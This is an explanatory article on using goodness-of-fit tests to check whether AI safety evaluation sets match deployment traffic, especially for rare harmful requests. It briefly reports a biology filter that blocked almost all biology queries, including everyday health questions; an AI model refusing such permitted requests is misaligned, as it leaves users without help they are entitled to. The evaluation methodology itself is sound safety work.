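# Can goodness-of-fit tests show that an AI evaluation set matches deployment traffic?

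## What it means for an evaluation set to match real use

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts on which a developer tests an AI model, usually before release. Deployment traffic is the stream of inputs that real users and programs send to the model. Developers draw conclusions about the traffic from results on the set, so it matters how closely the two resemble each other. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data could plausibly have come from a stated distribution. The best-known are the chi-square, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling tests. These tests are hard to apply to the requests most likely to lead to serious harm, because those requests make up a tiny share of traffic and an evaluation set of ordinary size may contain one or two of them, or none.

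### Why developers and regulators want a match

Developers build evaluation sets in several ways. Some write the prompts themselves. Anthropic, for example, tests its Claude models with synthetic messages about suicide and self-harm, which it groups as clearly concerning, benign or ambiguous. Others collect real prompts but keep only the hard ones. A developer can also take a random sample of recent conversations and have the new model answer them.

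The best evaluation method depends on the purpose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes two purposes. The first is to stress the model in situations that will seldom arise in practice. A stress test doesn't need to resemble traffic, and a set that copied traffic would make a poor stress test because nearly all its prompts would be harmless. The second is to learn what the model will do wrong in ordinary use, and how often, which requires a set that resembles traffic.

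*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment 21% of the time on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had previously led models to misbehave. In production, the rate was 0.0634% of responses. Using the test result as a forecast would therefore overestimate the production rate by a factor of more than 300. OpenAI warns that error rates on similar mental health sets "are not representative of average production traffic".

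Regulators also have an interest in this match. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that they have begun to treat pre-release evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. Kaur argues that such an evaluation needs enough prompts to separate signal from noise, evidence that good behavior carries over to prompts with different wording, and a test distribution that represents deployment. If all the harm occurred on one kind of prompt that made up nearly all of the traffic but almost none of the evaluation set, the model could pass every test and still fail nearly every user. This extreme case shows that a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without a further assumption linking the set to the traffic. The obvious candidate is that the set matches the traffic.

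### Three senses of "match"

That phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Equal category shares.** Someone sorts the prompts into categories, and each category makes up the same fraction, or share, of the set as of the traffic.
- **Equal prompt distributions.** Any kind of prompt, however one defines it, is as likely to turn up in the set as in the traffic.
- **Equal failure rates.** The model gives a harmful or otherwise unacceptable response to the same fraction of prompts in both.

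The strongest claim is that the evaluation set and deployment traffic have the same distribution of prompts. If they do, their category shares must match, and so must their failure rates, provided the model runs with the same settings and tools and the same graders judge the responses. Matching category shares alone do not guarantee that the prompt distributions or failure rates match.

An evaluation set can contain the same share of self-harm prompts as traffic and still understate how often a model fails on them. Suppose every self-harm prompt in the set is a single message, while in traffic half of them arrive partway through a long conversation. Anthropic's results suggest how much this could matter. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two evaluations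 differ in more than length, so the gap does not isolate the effect of a long conversation. If the failure rates of 1.4% and 14% are taken at face value, a developer would measure 1.4% on the evaluation set, while the rate in traffic would be the average of the two, 7.7%, which is more than five times as high.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If category *k* has share *s<sub>k</sub>* and the model fails on a fraction *f<sub>k</sub>* of its prompts, the overall failure rate is

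*F* = *s*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>K</sub>f<sub>K</sub>*.

When an evaluation set and deployment traffic have equal category shares, every *s<sub>k</sub>* matches, but the *f<sub>k</sub>* can still differ. A developer can reduce these differences by splitting categories more finely, for instance into single messages and long conversations, but each split leaves fewer prompts in each category. The overall failure rates can also agree by accident, when the set has too many easy prompts in one category and too many hard ones in another. That agreement may disappear with the next model, which will fail on different prompts.

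### An invented example with eight categories

In the invented example below, traffic falls into eight categories, five common and three harmful, and the evaluation set has 2,000 prompts.

| Category | Share of traffic | Expected count in 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common 1 | 30% | 600 |
| Common 2 | 25% | 500 |
| Common 3 | 25% | 500 |
| Common 4 | 15% | 300 |
| Common 5 | 4.9% | 98 |
| Self-harm | 0.08% | 1.6 |
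| Violent wrongdoing | 0.015% | 0.3 |
| Biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.1 |

The expected count is the number of prompts a category would hold on average if the developer drew the set at random from traffic. It equals the size of the set times the category's share of traffic. The expected count of 0.1 for biological weapons means that about nine in ten such sets would contain no prompt on that subject. The three harmful categories together account for one prompt in a thousand, so a typical set would hold two harmful prompts.

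### How the harmful shares compare with published figures

AI developers publish few rates of this kind, and the published rates measure different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages. The user figures are higher partly because a person who sends one worrying message among hundreds of ordinary ones counts as a whole user but adds only one message. Williams and colleagues counted the model's disallowed responses, not the users' requests. For biology, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports how many transcripts an AI model flagged among chats by contractors whom vendors had hired to give feedback on Anthropic's models. Those numbers come from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

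| Source | Subject | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Suicidal ideation or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| Williams and colleagues | Self-harm | Disallowed responses, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0037–0.0056% |
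| Williams and colleagues | Violent wrongdoing | Disallowed responses, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 0.016–0.035% |
| The Next Web | High-risk biology | Flagged transcripts per contractor exchange | 0.0009% |

The invented share of 0.08% for self-harm is close to the 0.05% of messages that OpenAI reports for suicidal thinking. A somewhat larger share is plausible because self-harm is a wider subject. At 0.05%, the expected count would be 1.0 instead of 1.6. OpenAI cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

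The invented share for violent wrongdoing, 0.015% of requests, is probably too low. Williams and colleagues found disallowed responses alone at that rate or higher. Harmful requests should outnumber disallowed responses because models refuse many of them, although some disallowed responses may answer harmless requests. For self-harm, the published figures are 50 messages per 100,000 and about 4 to 6 disallowed responses per 100,000, which differ by a factor of roughly ten. If the same factor held for violent wrongdoing, requests would make up 0.16% to 0.35% of traffic, and the expected count would be between 3 and 7. This is a rough guess, because the self-harm figures come from different periods and use different definitions. Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, programs that call the model directly, coding traffic and conversations with attached files.

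There is much less evidence about biological weapons. Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as contested and largely unmeasured. The contractor figure compares 1,197 flagged transcripts with about 133 million exchanges, which are different units. All but 62 of those transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The invented 0.005% is more than five times the flagged rate and may well be too high, though the comparison is loose because contractors are not the public.

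Flagged items are a poor stand-in for harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday health questions. A later version of the filter blocked about 85% fewer biology queries in Anthropic's testing. The number of flags would fall steeply after that change even if users kept asking exactly the same questions.

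Other published numbers have no denominator, so they can't be converted into a share of prompts. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of users asked how to build biological weapons or make poisons after the summer of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, including use from unsupported regions.

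### The vocabulary of testing

Every goodness-of-fit test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may lead the analyst to reject. Here the claim is that the prompts in the evaluation set were drawn independently at random from the same distribution as deployment traffic. The analyst calculates a single number that measures how much the data disagree with this hypothesis, and then the p-value, which is the probability of a disagreement at least that large if the hypothesis were true. The p-value is not the probability that the set matches the traffic. If it is below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the hypothesis.

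Suppose the set of 2,000 prompts contains no self-harm prompts. Random draws from deployment traffic would give 1.6 on average, and none about 20% of the time. A simple test that looks only for too few self-harm prompts therefore gives a p-value of 0.20, and the analyst does not reject the hypothesis that the set was drawn at random from that traffic.

A test's usefulness depends on its validity and power. A valid test run at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true match about 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test rejects when a mismatch of a given size exists, and it can differ greatly between categories of the same set. If a developer drew prompts from a source where Common 2 had a share of 20% instead of 25%, the set would hold about 400 Common 2 prompts instead of 500, and a test on that count would reject more than 99.9% of the time. If the source had no self-harm prompts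 at all, their count would always be zero and the p-value always 0.20, so the simple test for a shortage of self-harm prompts would have zero power to detect their complete absence.

Tests also differ in whether they treat the deployment shares as known. A one-sample test compares the evaluation set with shares that the analyst treats as exact. A two-sample test compares it with a reference sample of deployment traffic and allows for chance variation in both. Developers seldom know the exact shares, so strictly speaking they usually face a two-sample problem. For common categories, a large reference sample makes the distinction unimportant. But in the invented example, a reference sample of a million prompts would contain only about 50 about biological weapons, which gives a standard error of about 14% of the estimated share.

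### What certification demands

Certifying a match requires a specific claim, a margin (the largest difference that still counts as a match), and a limit on the chance of certifying wrongly. Williams and colleagues provide a good example, although their claim concerns the model's behavior, not its prompts. They predicted that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of 0.00286% or more, with a 5% chance of error. In about 700,000 sampled responses, a behavior at exactly that rate would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that their audit would catch any behavior that appeared at least ten times and that at most ten new types existed, so the total chance of missing one was at most ten times 0.5%, which is the 5% they allowed.

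Certifying that a model's failure rate is low can take far fewer prompts than detecting a difference between two models. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of error. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time.

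For prompts, the claim might be that every category's share in the source of the evaluation set is within a chosen margin of its share in traffic. Equivalence tests are designed for claims of this form. Their null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin. How much passing the test shows depends on the margin. A source with no harmful prompts could meet a margin of one percentage point, because the three harmful categories together make up only 0.1% of traffic.

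## The chi-square test and the expected-count condition

Karl Pearson introduced the chi-square test in 1900, and it is still the standard way to compare the observed counts in a set of categories with the counts expected from stated shares. It suits evaluation sets because developers often sort prompts by subject. The test requires that the expected counts not be too small. In the eight-category example, three of them are below 2, so a developer who ran the test could not assume the p-value was accurate. There are several ways to get a trustworthy p-value, but none of them makes a set of 2,000 prompts large enough to reveal that biological weapons prompts are missing.

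### Pearson's statistic

Let *O<sub>k</sub>* be the number of prompts observed in category *k* and *E<sub>k</sub>* the expected count. Pearson's statistic is

*X*² = (*O*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)²/*E*<sub>1</sub> + (*O*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>2</sub>)²/*E*<sub>2</sub> + … + (*O<sub>K</sub>* − *E<sub>K</sub>*)²/*E<sub>K</sub>*.

Squaring the differences between observed and expected counts keeps surpluses and shortages from canceling out. Dividing by the expected count puts the categories on a common scale, since a difference of 20 prompts is ordinary when 500 are expected but extraordinary when only 2 are.

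With eight categories, the test has seven degrees of freedom, because the counts must add up to 2,000 and so seven of them determine the eighth. The analyst rejects a match at the 5% level if *X*² exceeds 14.07. The test works well for large mismatches in common categories. If Common 2 had 400 prompts instead of the expected 500, that category alone would add 100²/500 = 20 to *X*², and the analyst would reject the match.

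The harmful categories behave differently:

| Category | Expected count | Added by 0 prompts | Added by 1 prompt | Added by 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Biological weapons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 36.1 |

An empty category adds exactly its expected count to the statistic, since (0 − *E*)²/*E* = *E*. If a set has no harmful prompts, those categories therefore add only 2.0 in total, and the set will pass unless the common categories are far from their expected counts. One biological weapons prompt adds 8.1, more than half the critical value, and two add 36.1, which guarantees rejection however well the other categories fit. The chance presence of a very rare prompt thus raises the statistic far more than its absence does, even though the developer's main worry in a safety evaluation is that the set lacks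 such prompts.

### Where the chi-square distribution comes from

To turn *X*² into a p-value, the analyst needs to know how it varies when the null hypothesis is true. The usual approximation takes four steps:

1. If a developer draws *n* prompts at random from traffic, the count in a category with share *s* has mean *E* = *ns* and variance *E*(1 − *s*).
2. When *E* is large, the central limit theorem makes the count approximately normal, so the scaled deviation (*O* − *E*)/√*E* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 − *s*.
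3. *X*² is the sum of the squares of these *K* scaled deviations. Because the counts have a fixed total, the sum varies like the sum of squares of only *K* − 1 independent standard normal variables.
4. Such a sum has, by definition, a chi-square distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The second step fails when expected counts are small. In the example, about 90.5% of randomly drawn sets contain no biological weapons prompts, 9.0% contain one, and 0.5% contain two or more. The scaled deviations for 0, 1 and 2 prompts are −0.3, 2.8 and 6.0, and no values between these are possible. A standard normal variable would exceed 2.8 only about once in 400 draws, but about one in ten sets contains at least one biological weapons prompt.

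The average of *X*² is still correct, because each category contributes 1 − *s* on average and these contributions sum to exactly 7. But the variance of *X*² in the example is about 28, compared with 14 for a chi-square variable with seven degrees of freedom, because each category adds roughly 1/*E* to it. The biological weapons category accounts for 10 of the extra 14.

### Cochran's rule

Textbooks often say that every expected count must be at least 5, which is a cruder rule than the one the statistician William Cochran proposed. In *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit*, Cochran (1952) reviewed research on the minimum expected count and set a tolerance for error in the p-value. The exact p-value should lie between 0.04 and 0.06 when the chi-square table gives 0.05, and between 0.007 and 0.015 when the table gives 0.01.

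Cochran gave a working rule in 1954. *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) quotes it in full. For tables with more than one degree of freedom, the rule allows expected counts as low as 1 if few of them are below 5. Cochran's illustration of "few" was one cell in five, or two in ten. The example breaks both parts of the rule, because three of its eight expected counts are below 5 and two of those are below 1.

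Cochran gave no basis for these numbers, so Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked them by computer. They listed 1.3 million small tables that satisfy the rule and calculated how often *X*² would exceed the tabled 5% value in each. Cochran's limits of 0.04 and 0.06 were about right for 2 × 4 and 2 × 5 tables, and 3 × 3 tables did even better. The 2 × 3 tables did worse, with 73 of roughly a million falling outside even the wider limits of 0.03 and 0.07.

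This check concerns contingency tables, which classify items in two ways, and it treats both row and column totals as fixed. Comparing an evaluation set with a reference sample produces such a table, with two rows and one column per category, but comparing it with known traffic shares does not. The 1.3 million tables held at most 125 observations each, and by design none broke the rule. The results are good evidence that Cochran's rule is safe to follow, but they don't show how large the error is for a set that breaks it as badly as the example does.

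The common version of the rule can also be too lenient. The Handbook of Biological Statistics' *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests* gives the example of 11 people with a torn knee ligament, nine in the right knee and two in the left. If both knees were equally at risk, each expected count would be 5.5, which meets the common rule. The chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.035 and the exact test gives 0.065, so only the chi-square test rejects equal risk at the 5% level. Cochran's rule would not have allowed the chi-square test here, because two categories give only one degree of freedom.

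### Studies of known shares

Other statisticians have studied the one-sample case, in which the shares are known. In 1970, Yarnold derived a more accurate expansion for the distribution of Pearson's statistic and used it to check the chi-square approximation. Siotani and Fujikoshi, who extended this work to related statistics, noted that the proposed minimum counts differed widely.

Koehler and Larntz (1978), in *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, explain much of the disagreement. They simulated sets with 3 to 1,000 categories under nine patterns of shares, usually 2,500 sets for each combination. When all categories had equal shares, the chi-square approximation was adequate with expected counts as low as 0.25, provided there were at least three categories, at least ten observations and a squared sample size at least ten times the number of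 categories. When shares were unequal and many expected counts were below 1, the test rejected true matches too often.

One pattern had a single extremely rare category among many equally likely ones. The chi-square approximation worked well for this pattern with one degree of freedom fewer than usual, because the rare category was nearly always empty and the test was in effect a test of the remaining categories.

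Resin (2021), in *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests*, reached a similar conclusion from a million simulated cases, each with 100 observations in five categories. The chi-square approximation was accurate in most cases but tended to make small p-values too small, and the errors were typically larger when a category had a small expected count. In one case where a category had an expected count of 0.2, the approximation gave a p-value of 0.007, while the exact value was 0.019.

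Software makers have turned this literature into rules that differ by a factor of five. StatsDirect's *Chi-square Goodness of Fit Test* repeats the minimum of 0.25 from Koehler and Larntz but leaves out their condition that the shares be equal. Minitab's *Are the results of my chi-square test invalid?* accepts expected counts as low as 1.25 if no more than half are below 5. With the traffic shares of the example, a developer would need sets of these sizes:

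| Condition | Smallest set that meets it | Expected biological weapons prompts |
|---|---|---|
| StatsDirect: all counts at least 0.25 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Minitab: all at least 1.25, at most half below 5 | 25,000 | 1.25 |
| Cochran's rule: all at least 1, at most one in five below 5 | 33,334 | 1.7 |
| Common version: all at least 5 | 100,000 | 5 |

The last column also shows how much would be added to the statistic if the set had no biological weapons prompts. For a set of 100,000 prompts, which meets the strictest of these conditions, the addition would be only 5, and the critical value is 14.07. At that size, if the source of the set had no such prompts but otherwise matched traffic, the test would reject about 17% of the time. These conditions all concern the test's validity, and a test that meets them may still have very little power.

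### How far off the p-value is with 2,000 prompts

The error in the example can be calculated by modeling the rare counts as Poisson variables, as is standard for rare events, and using the chi-square approximation only for the five common categories. With the tabled critical value of 14.07, the test would reject a true match about 7.9% of the time instead of 5%. About half of these false alarms would come from the one set in ten that happened to include a biological weapons prompt.

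The test would reject a set from a source with no harmful prompts only about 1.7% of the time. The harmful categories would always add 2.0 to the chi-square statistic, so the common categories would have to add more than 12.07 by chance. The test would be more than four times as likely to reject a set drawn honestly from traffic than to reject this one.

### Exact and Monte Carlo p-values

The most direct fix is to replace the chi-square approximation with an exact test. An exact test lists every possible set of counts and calculates the probability of each under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the total probability of the sets whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Kroonenberg and Verbeek illustrate the difference with 12 patients who had one of two operations or none. The chi-square approximation gives a p-value of 0.0498, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and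 the exact test gives 0.12.

Listing every outcome soon becomes impractical. There are about 26 billion billion ways to distribute 2,000 prompts among eight categories. Resin devised an algorithm that examines only outcomes near the expected counts, and it ran about 50 times as fast as a full listing in tests with five categories. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of categories. Resin also found that the algorithm slowed drastically when a category's share was far below one divided by the sample size, and had to add a shortcut for that case. The biological weapons category in the example has a share that small.

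Simulation avoids the problem. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2014), in *Some deficiencies of χ2 and classical exact tests of significance*, describe the procedure, which is simple when the shares are known:

1. Calculate the statistic for the real evaluation set.
2. Draw a simulated set of the same size from the traffic shares and calculate its statistic.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Take as the p-value the fraction of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one.

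The only error left is simulation noise. If the exact p-value is *P* and the analyst runs *L* simulations, the standard error of the estimate is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*L*). With 10,000 simulations and a p-value of 0.05, this is about 0.002, and running more simulations reduces it further. To compare the evaluation set with a reference sample, the analyst can instead pool the two samples and randomly shuffle the prompts between them.

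Either method restores the test's validity if the prompts are independent draws. Clusters of prompts from the same user would violate this assumption. In the example, the correct critical value is about 15.8 instead of 14.07, and using it lowers the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 5%. The higher critical value also reduces the test's power to reject a source with no harmful prompts, from 1.7% to about 0.8%.

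### Merging categories

The traditional fix is to merge rare categories until the expected counts are large enough. A developer could combine self-harm, violent wrongdoing and biological weapons into one harmful category with an expected count of 2.0. Six categories would remain, only one with an expected count below 5, so Cochran's rule would hold. The false-alarm rate with the tabled critical value would be about 5.2%, close to the intended 5%.

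The merged test can't distinguish between kinds of harm. Two self-harm prompts match the expected count of 2.0 exactly, and so would two prompts about biological weapons, although the second outcome would be far stranger. The test would also rarely detect a complete absence of harmful prompts. It would reject a source with none about 5.9% of the time, barely more often than it rejects a true match.

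To meet the usual minimum expected count of 5, the developer would have to merge the harmful categories with Common 5, giving a merged category with an expected count of 100. That category would add nothing to the chi-square statistic if the set had 100 Common 5 prompts and no harmful ones. The p-value would be valid, but the test could not show whether the set contained harmful prompts.

Merging also gives the analyst some discretion over the result. NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test* notes that the number and definition of the groups affect the test's power. Perkins and colleagues call merging "a black art" that can improperly influence the outcome. A developer who merges categories should choose the grouping before seeing the counts.

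### Statistics that do not divide by tiny expected counts

Perkins and colleagues argue that Pearson's statistic has a more basic problem than an inaccurate p-value. Dividing by expected values near zero magnifies the noise from rare categories so much that it hides real mismatches elsewhere, even when the p-value is exact. They propose using the root-mean-square difference between observed and expected shares, which weights every category's difference equally, and computing its p-value by simulation.

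Andrew Gelman's blog post *Chi-square FAIL when many cells have small expected values* (2011) discusses a genetics example in which many expected counts are near zero. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.693, and the equally weighted test gives 0.039. Only one cell fits badly, and it is one of the largest in the table. Gelman explains the difference by arguing that noise from the nearly empty cells dilutes the signal from that cell in Pearson's statistic. The effect doesn't depend on very small counts. A commenter on the post compared two opinion polls in which every expected count was above 5, and got p-values of 0.087 from Pearson's test and 0.008 from the equally weighted test.

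These examples involve mismatches in large categories. The equally weighted statistic is even less useful than Pearson's for detecting a missing rare category. In the example, the sum of squared differences between observed and expected counts averages about 1,500 under a true match, and nearly all of it comes from the common categories. The absence of all three harmful categories contributes 1.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 2.66. Another commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog argued more generally that an analyst who keeps all the rare categories is probably interested in them, so the equally weighted statistic would be of little use.

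Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, propose a compromise for data with a great many categories. Their truncated chi-square statistic for *d* categories is

*T* = sum over all categories of [(*O<sub>k</sub>* − *E<sub>k</sub>*)² − *O<sub>k</sub>*] / max(*s<sub>k</sub>*, 1/*d*).

The truncated version of Pearson's statistic keeps the denominator from falling below 1/*d*, the share each category would have if all *d* were equal. Its critical value is set by simulation. In one experiment with 400 observations, 1,000 categories and very unequal shares, Pearson's statistic had a huge variance and poor power against a mismatch concentrated in the two largest categories. The truncated version had much better power.

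With eight categories the floor is 0.125, which is 2,500 times the share of biological weapons prompts. When *T* is divided by 2,000 to put it on the same scale as *X*², a single biological weapons prompt changes it by less than 0.001, compared with the 8.1 it added to Pearson's statistic. Chance appearances therefore no longer cause false alarms. The absence of all three harmful categories adds about 0.01, compared with 2.0 for Pearson's statistic, so the test also loses the little sensitivity that Pearson's had to their absence.

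Balakrishnan and Wasserman also describe a test by Valiant and Valiant that handles the rarest categories separately, comparing their combined count with its expected value. This is closer to what a safety evaluation needs, but this part of the test rejects only when there are too many rare prompts. A developer looking for missing prompts would have to change it to reject when there are too few. Even then, with an expected count of 2.0, a count of zero would not be unusual enough to reject at the 5% level.

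### A limit that applies to every valid test

With 2,000 prompts, no valid 5% test can detect a complete absence of biological weapons prompts more than 5.5% of the time, whatever statistic it uses and however the analyst computes the p-value. If a source has no such prompts but otherwise matches traffic exactly, its sets look just like random draws from traffic that happen to contain none, and 90.5% of draws from traffic contain none. A test that rejected more than 5.5% of these sets would therefore reject more than 0.905 × 5.5% ≈ 5% of all true matches, which would make it invalid.

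In general, if a category with share *s* is missing, the power of a test at level *α* can't exceed *α*/(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For all three harmful categories together, with a share of 0.1%, the ceiling is 37%. The tests discussed above fall far short of it:

| Test on 2,000 prompts | Rejects a true match | Rejects a source with no harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, eight categories, tabled critical value | 7.9% | 1.7% |
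| Pearson, eight categories, exact critical value | 5% | 0.8% |
| Pearson, harmful categories merged into one | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| Ceiling for any valid 5% test | 5% | 37% |

A developer could reach the ceiling only by ignoring the common categories and randomly rejecting 37% of the sets that contain no harmful prompts, which nobody would do in practice. The ceiling is useful because it shows that there is too little data, which only more prompts can fix.

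### How many prompts it takes to detect a missing category

The simplest test for a missing category is to count its prompts and reject the set if there are none. This test is valid at the 5% level if a set drawn from traffic has at least a 95% chance of containing one or more such prompts, which requires (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*s*. Biological weapons prompts have a share of 0.005%, so the set would need about 60,000 prompts. A source with no biological weapons prompts would then fail every time. By the limit above, no valid test could guarantee this with a smaller set.

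The eight-category test needs several times as many prompts as the direct count. For 80% power with seven degrees of freedom, the standard formula requires the mismatch to add about 14.35 to the average of the statistic. A missing category adds its expected count, which is 0.00005 per prompt, so the developer needs 14.35/0.00005, or about 287,000 prompts. The formula somewhat overestimates the requirement because it allows for chance variation in the missing category's count, which is always zero. Correcting for this reduces the requirement to about 220,000. With 60,000 prompts, where the direct count would always succeed, the eight-category test would reject only about 9% of the time. It needs more data because it looks for every kind of mismatch at once, so a mismatch in one category has to stand out against chance variation in the other seven.

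| Missing from the source | Direct count | Eight-category test, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons prompts | 60,000 | 220,000 (287,000 by the standard formula) |
| All three harmful categories | 3,000 | 12,000 (14,000 by the standard formula) |

A large developer could collect sets of this size. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 responses for their forecast. But these figures are for a missing category. A partial shortage is harder to detect. If the source had half the correct share of biological weapons prompts, a developer would need about 400,000 prompts for 80% power with a direct count, and about a million with the eight-category test.

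For a direct count, the developer has to choose the category in advance and label its prompts reliably, since at these rates a handful of wrongly labeled prompts could hide a complete absence. Counting several categories separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. Compensating by dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the three harmful categories would raise the requirement for biological weapons from 60,000 prompts to about 82,000. The estimated share of biological weapons prompts is also uncertain. If it came from a reference sample of a million prompts and the true share were one standard error lower, the requirement would rise from 60,000 to about 70,000.

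## Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and tests on the text itself

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling tests compare numbers, such as the length of each prompt or a score for how harmful it is, so unlike the chi-square test, they don't require a developer to choose categories. But they are even worse than the chi-square test at revealing that rare harmful requests are missing. Suppose harmful prompts make up 0.1% of traffic and the source of the evaluation set has none. Even with a perfect harm score, the Anderson–Darling test needs roughly 400,000 prompts to detect the difference and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test about 1.8 million, while a direct count of harmful prompts needs 3,000. Newer tests compare the text of the prompts. They easily distinguish a typical safety benchmark from ordinary traffic, but the absence of a rare category hardly changes their results.

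### Comparing two curves

Both tests start from the cumulative distribution function *F*(*x*), which is the probability that a randomly drawn value is at most *x*. If 70% of the prompts in traffic are at most 50 words long, then *F*(50) = 0.7. The analyst draws the same curve for the evaluation set, where *F<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the fraction of its *n* prompts with a value of at most *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

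*D* = max over *x* of |*F<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)|.

If 74% of the prompts in the set are at most 50 words long, *D* is at least 0.04.

One table of critical values works for any continuous variable. Border (2021) explains in *Lecture 23* that replacing each value with its percentile in traffic leaves *D* unchanged. If the evaluation set matches traffic, these percentiles are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the original variable was. For large sets, the 5% critical value is 1.36/√*n*, which is 0.030 for 2,000 prompts.

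The Anderson–Darling statistic uses the gap at every point of the curve:

*A*² = *n* ∫ (*F<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) − *F*(*x*))² / [*F*(*x*)(1 − *F*(*x*))] d*F*(*x*).

The divisor adjusts for chance variation, which is smaller near the ends of the curve. Under a true match, *F<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) has variance *F*(*x*)(1 − *F*(*x*))/*n*. The divisor is 0.25 at the median and about 0.001 at the 99.9th percentile, so the same squared gap counts about 250 times as much there. The average of *A*² under a true match is 1, and the 5% critical value is about 2.49. Harmful prompts should get the highest harm scores, so this emphasis on the tails seems well suited to a safety evaluation.

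Neither test uses anything about a prompt except the chosen number. Two sets can have identical distributions of length and cover entirely different subjects.

### Why the categories need an order

A cumulative curve only makes sense if the values have an order. Subject categories have none, so if an analyst numbers them anyway, the result will depend on the numbering.

Suppose the set of 2,000 prompts in the eight-category example has 35 more than expected in each of Common 1 and Common 3, and 35 fewer in each of Common 2 and Common 4. It has the expected 98 prompts in Common 5, two about self-harm, and none in the other two harmful categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest running surplus or shortage, divided by 2,000.

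| Order of the common categories | Running surplus | *D* | p-value from the standard table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 35, 0, 35, 0, 0 | 0.0175 | 0.57 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 35, 70, 35, 0, 0 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

Both rows use the same data, but only the second order leads to rejection. Pearson's chi-square statistic is 11.5 for both, below the critical value of 14.07. An analyst who chose the order after seeing the counts could always maximize *D* by putting the surpluses first.

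Carruth, Tygert and Ward (2012), in *A comparison of the discrete Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Euclidean distance*, found the same problem in real data. They calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value for the genetics example that Gelman discussed, which covers 8,297 people, under ten orderings of the categories. Some p-values were above the 0.039 given by the equally weighted test and some were below. The colors of 62 candies from one bag gave a similarly unstable result.

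When values have a natural order, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can be much better than chi-square. Carruth and colleagues tested whether the ten integers from 100 to 109 could be random draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 100. The chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.999, because no value appeared more than once and the statistic ignores how close the values are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave 0.0075, because none of the ten numbers was below the mean. An analyst can reasonably use the test on prompt length or a harm score, but not on subject labels, which have no natural order.

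### What ties do to the p-value

The standard critical values assume a continuous variable, where no two prompts have the same value. Harm scores often violate this assumption because graders typically give whole numbers on a short scale. The percentiles of these scores are not evenly distributed, and *D* can reach its maximum at only a few points. The p-values from the standard table are therefore too large, so the test rejects less often than it should.

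The error can be large. If a score takes only two values, each with a share of 50%, a test of 2,000 prompts at the nominal 5% level rejects a true match only about 0.7% of the time. If a grader instead scores prompts from 0 to 10 and 95% of traffic gets a 0, the test rejects only when the number of prompts at or below some score differs from the expected number by about 61 or more. The number of zeros has a standard deviation of about 10, so a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. The test is still valid, in that it seldom rejects a true match, but it has lost most of its power.

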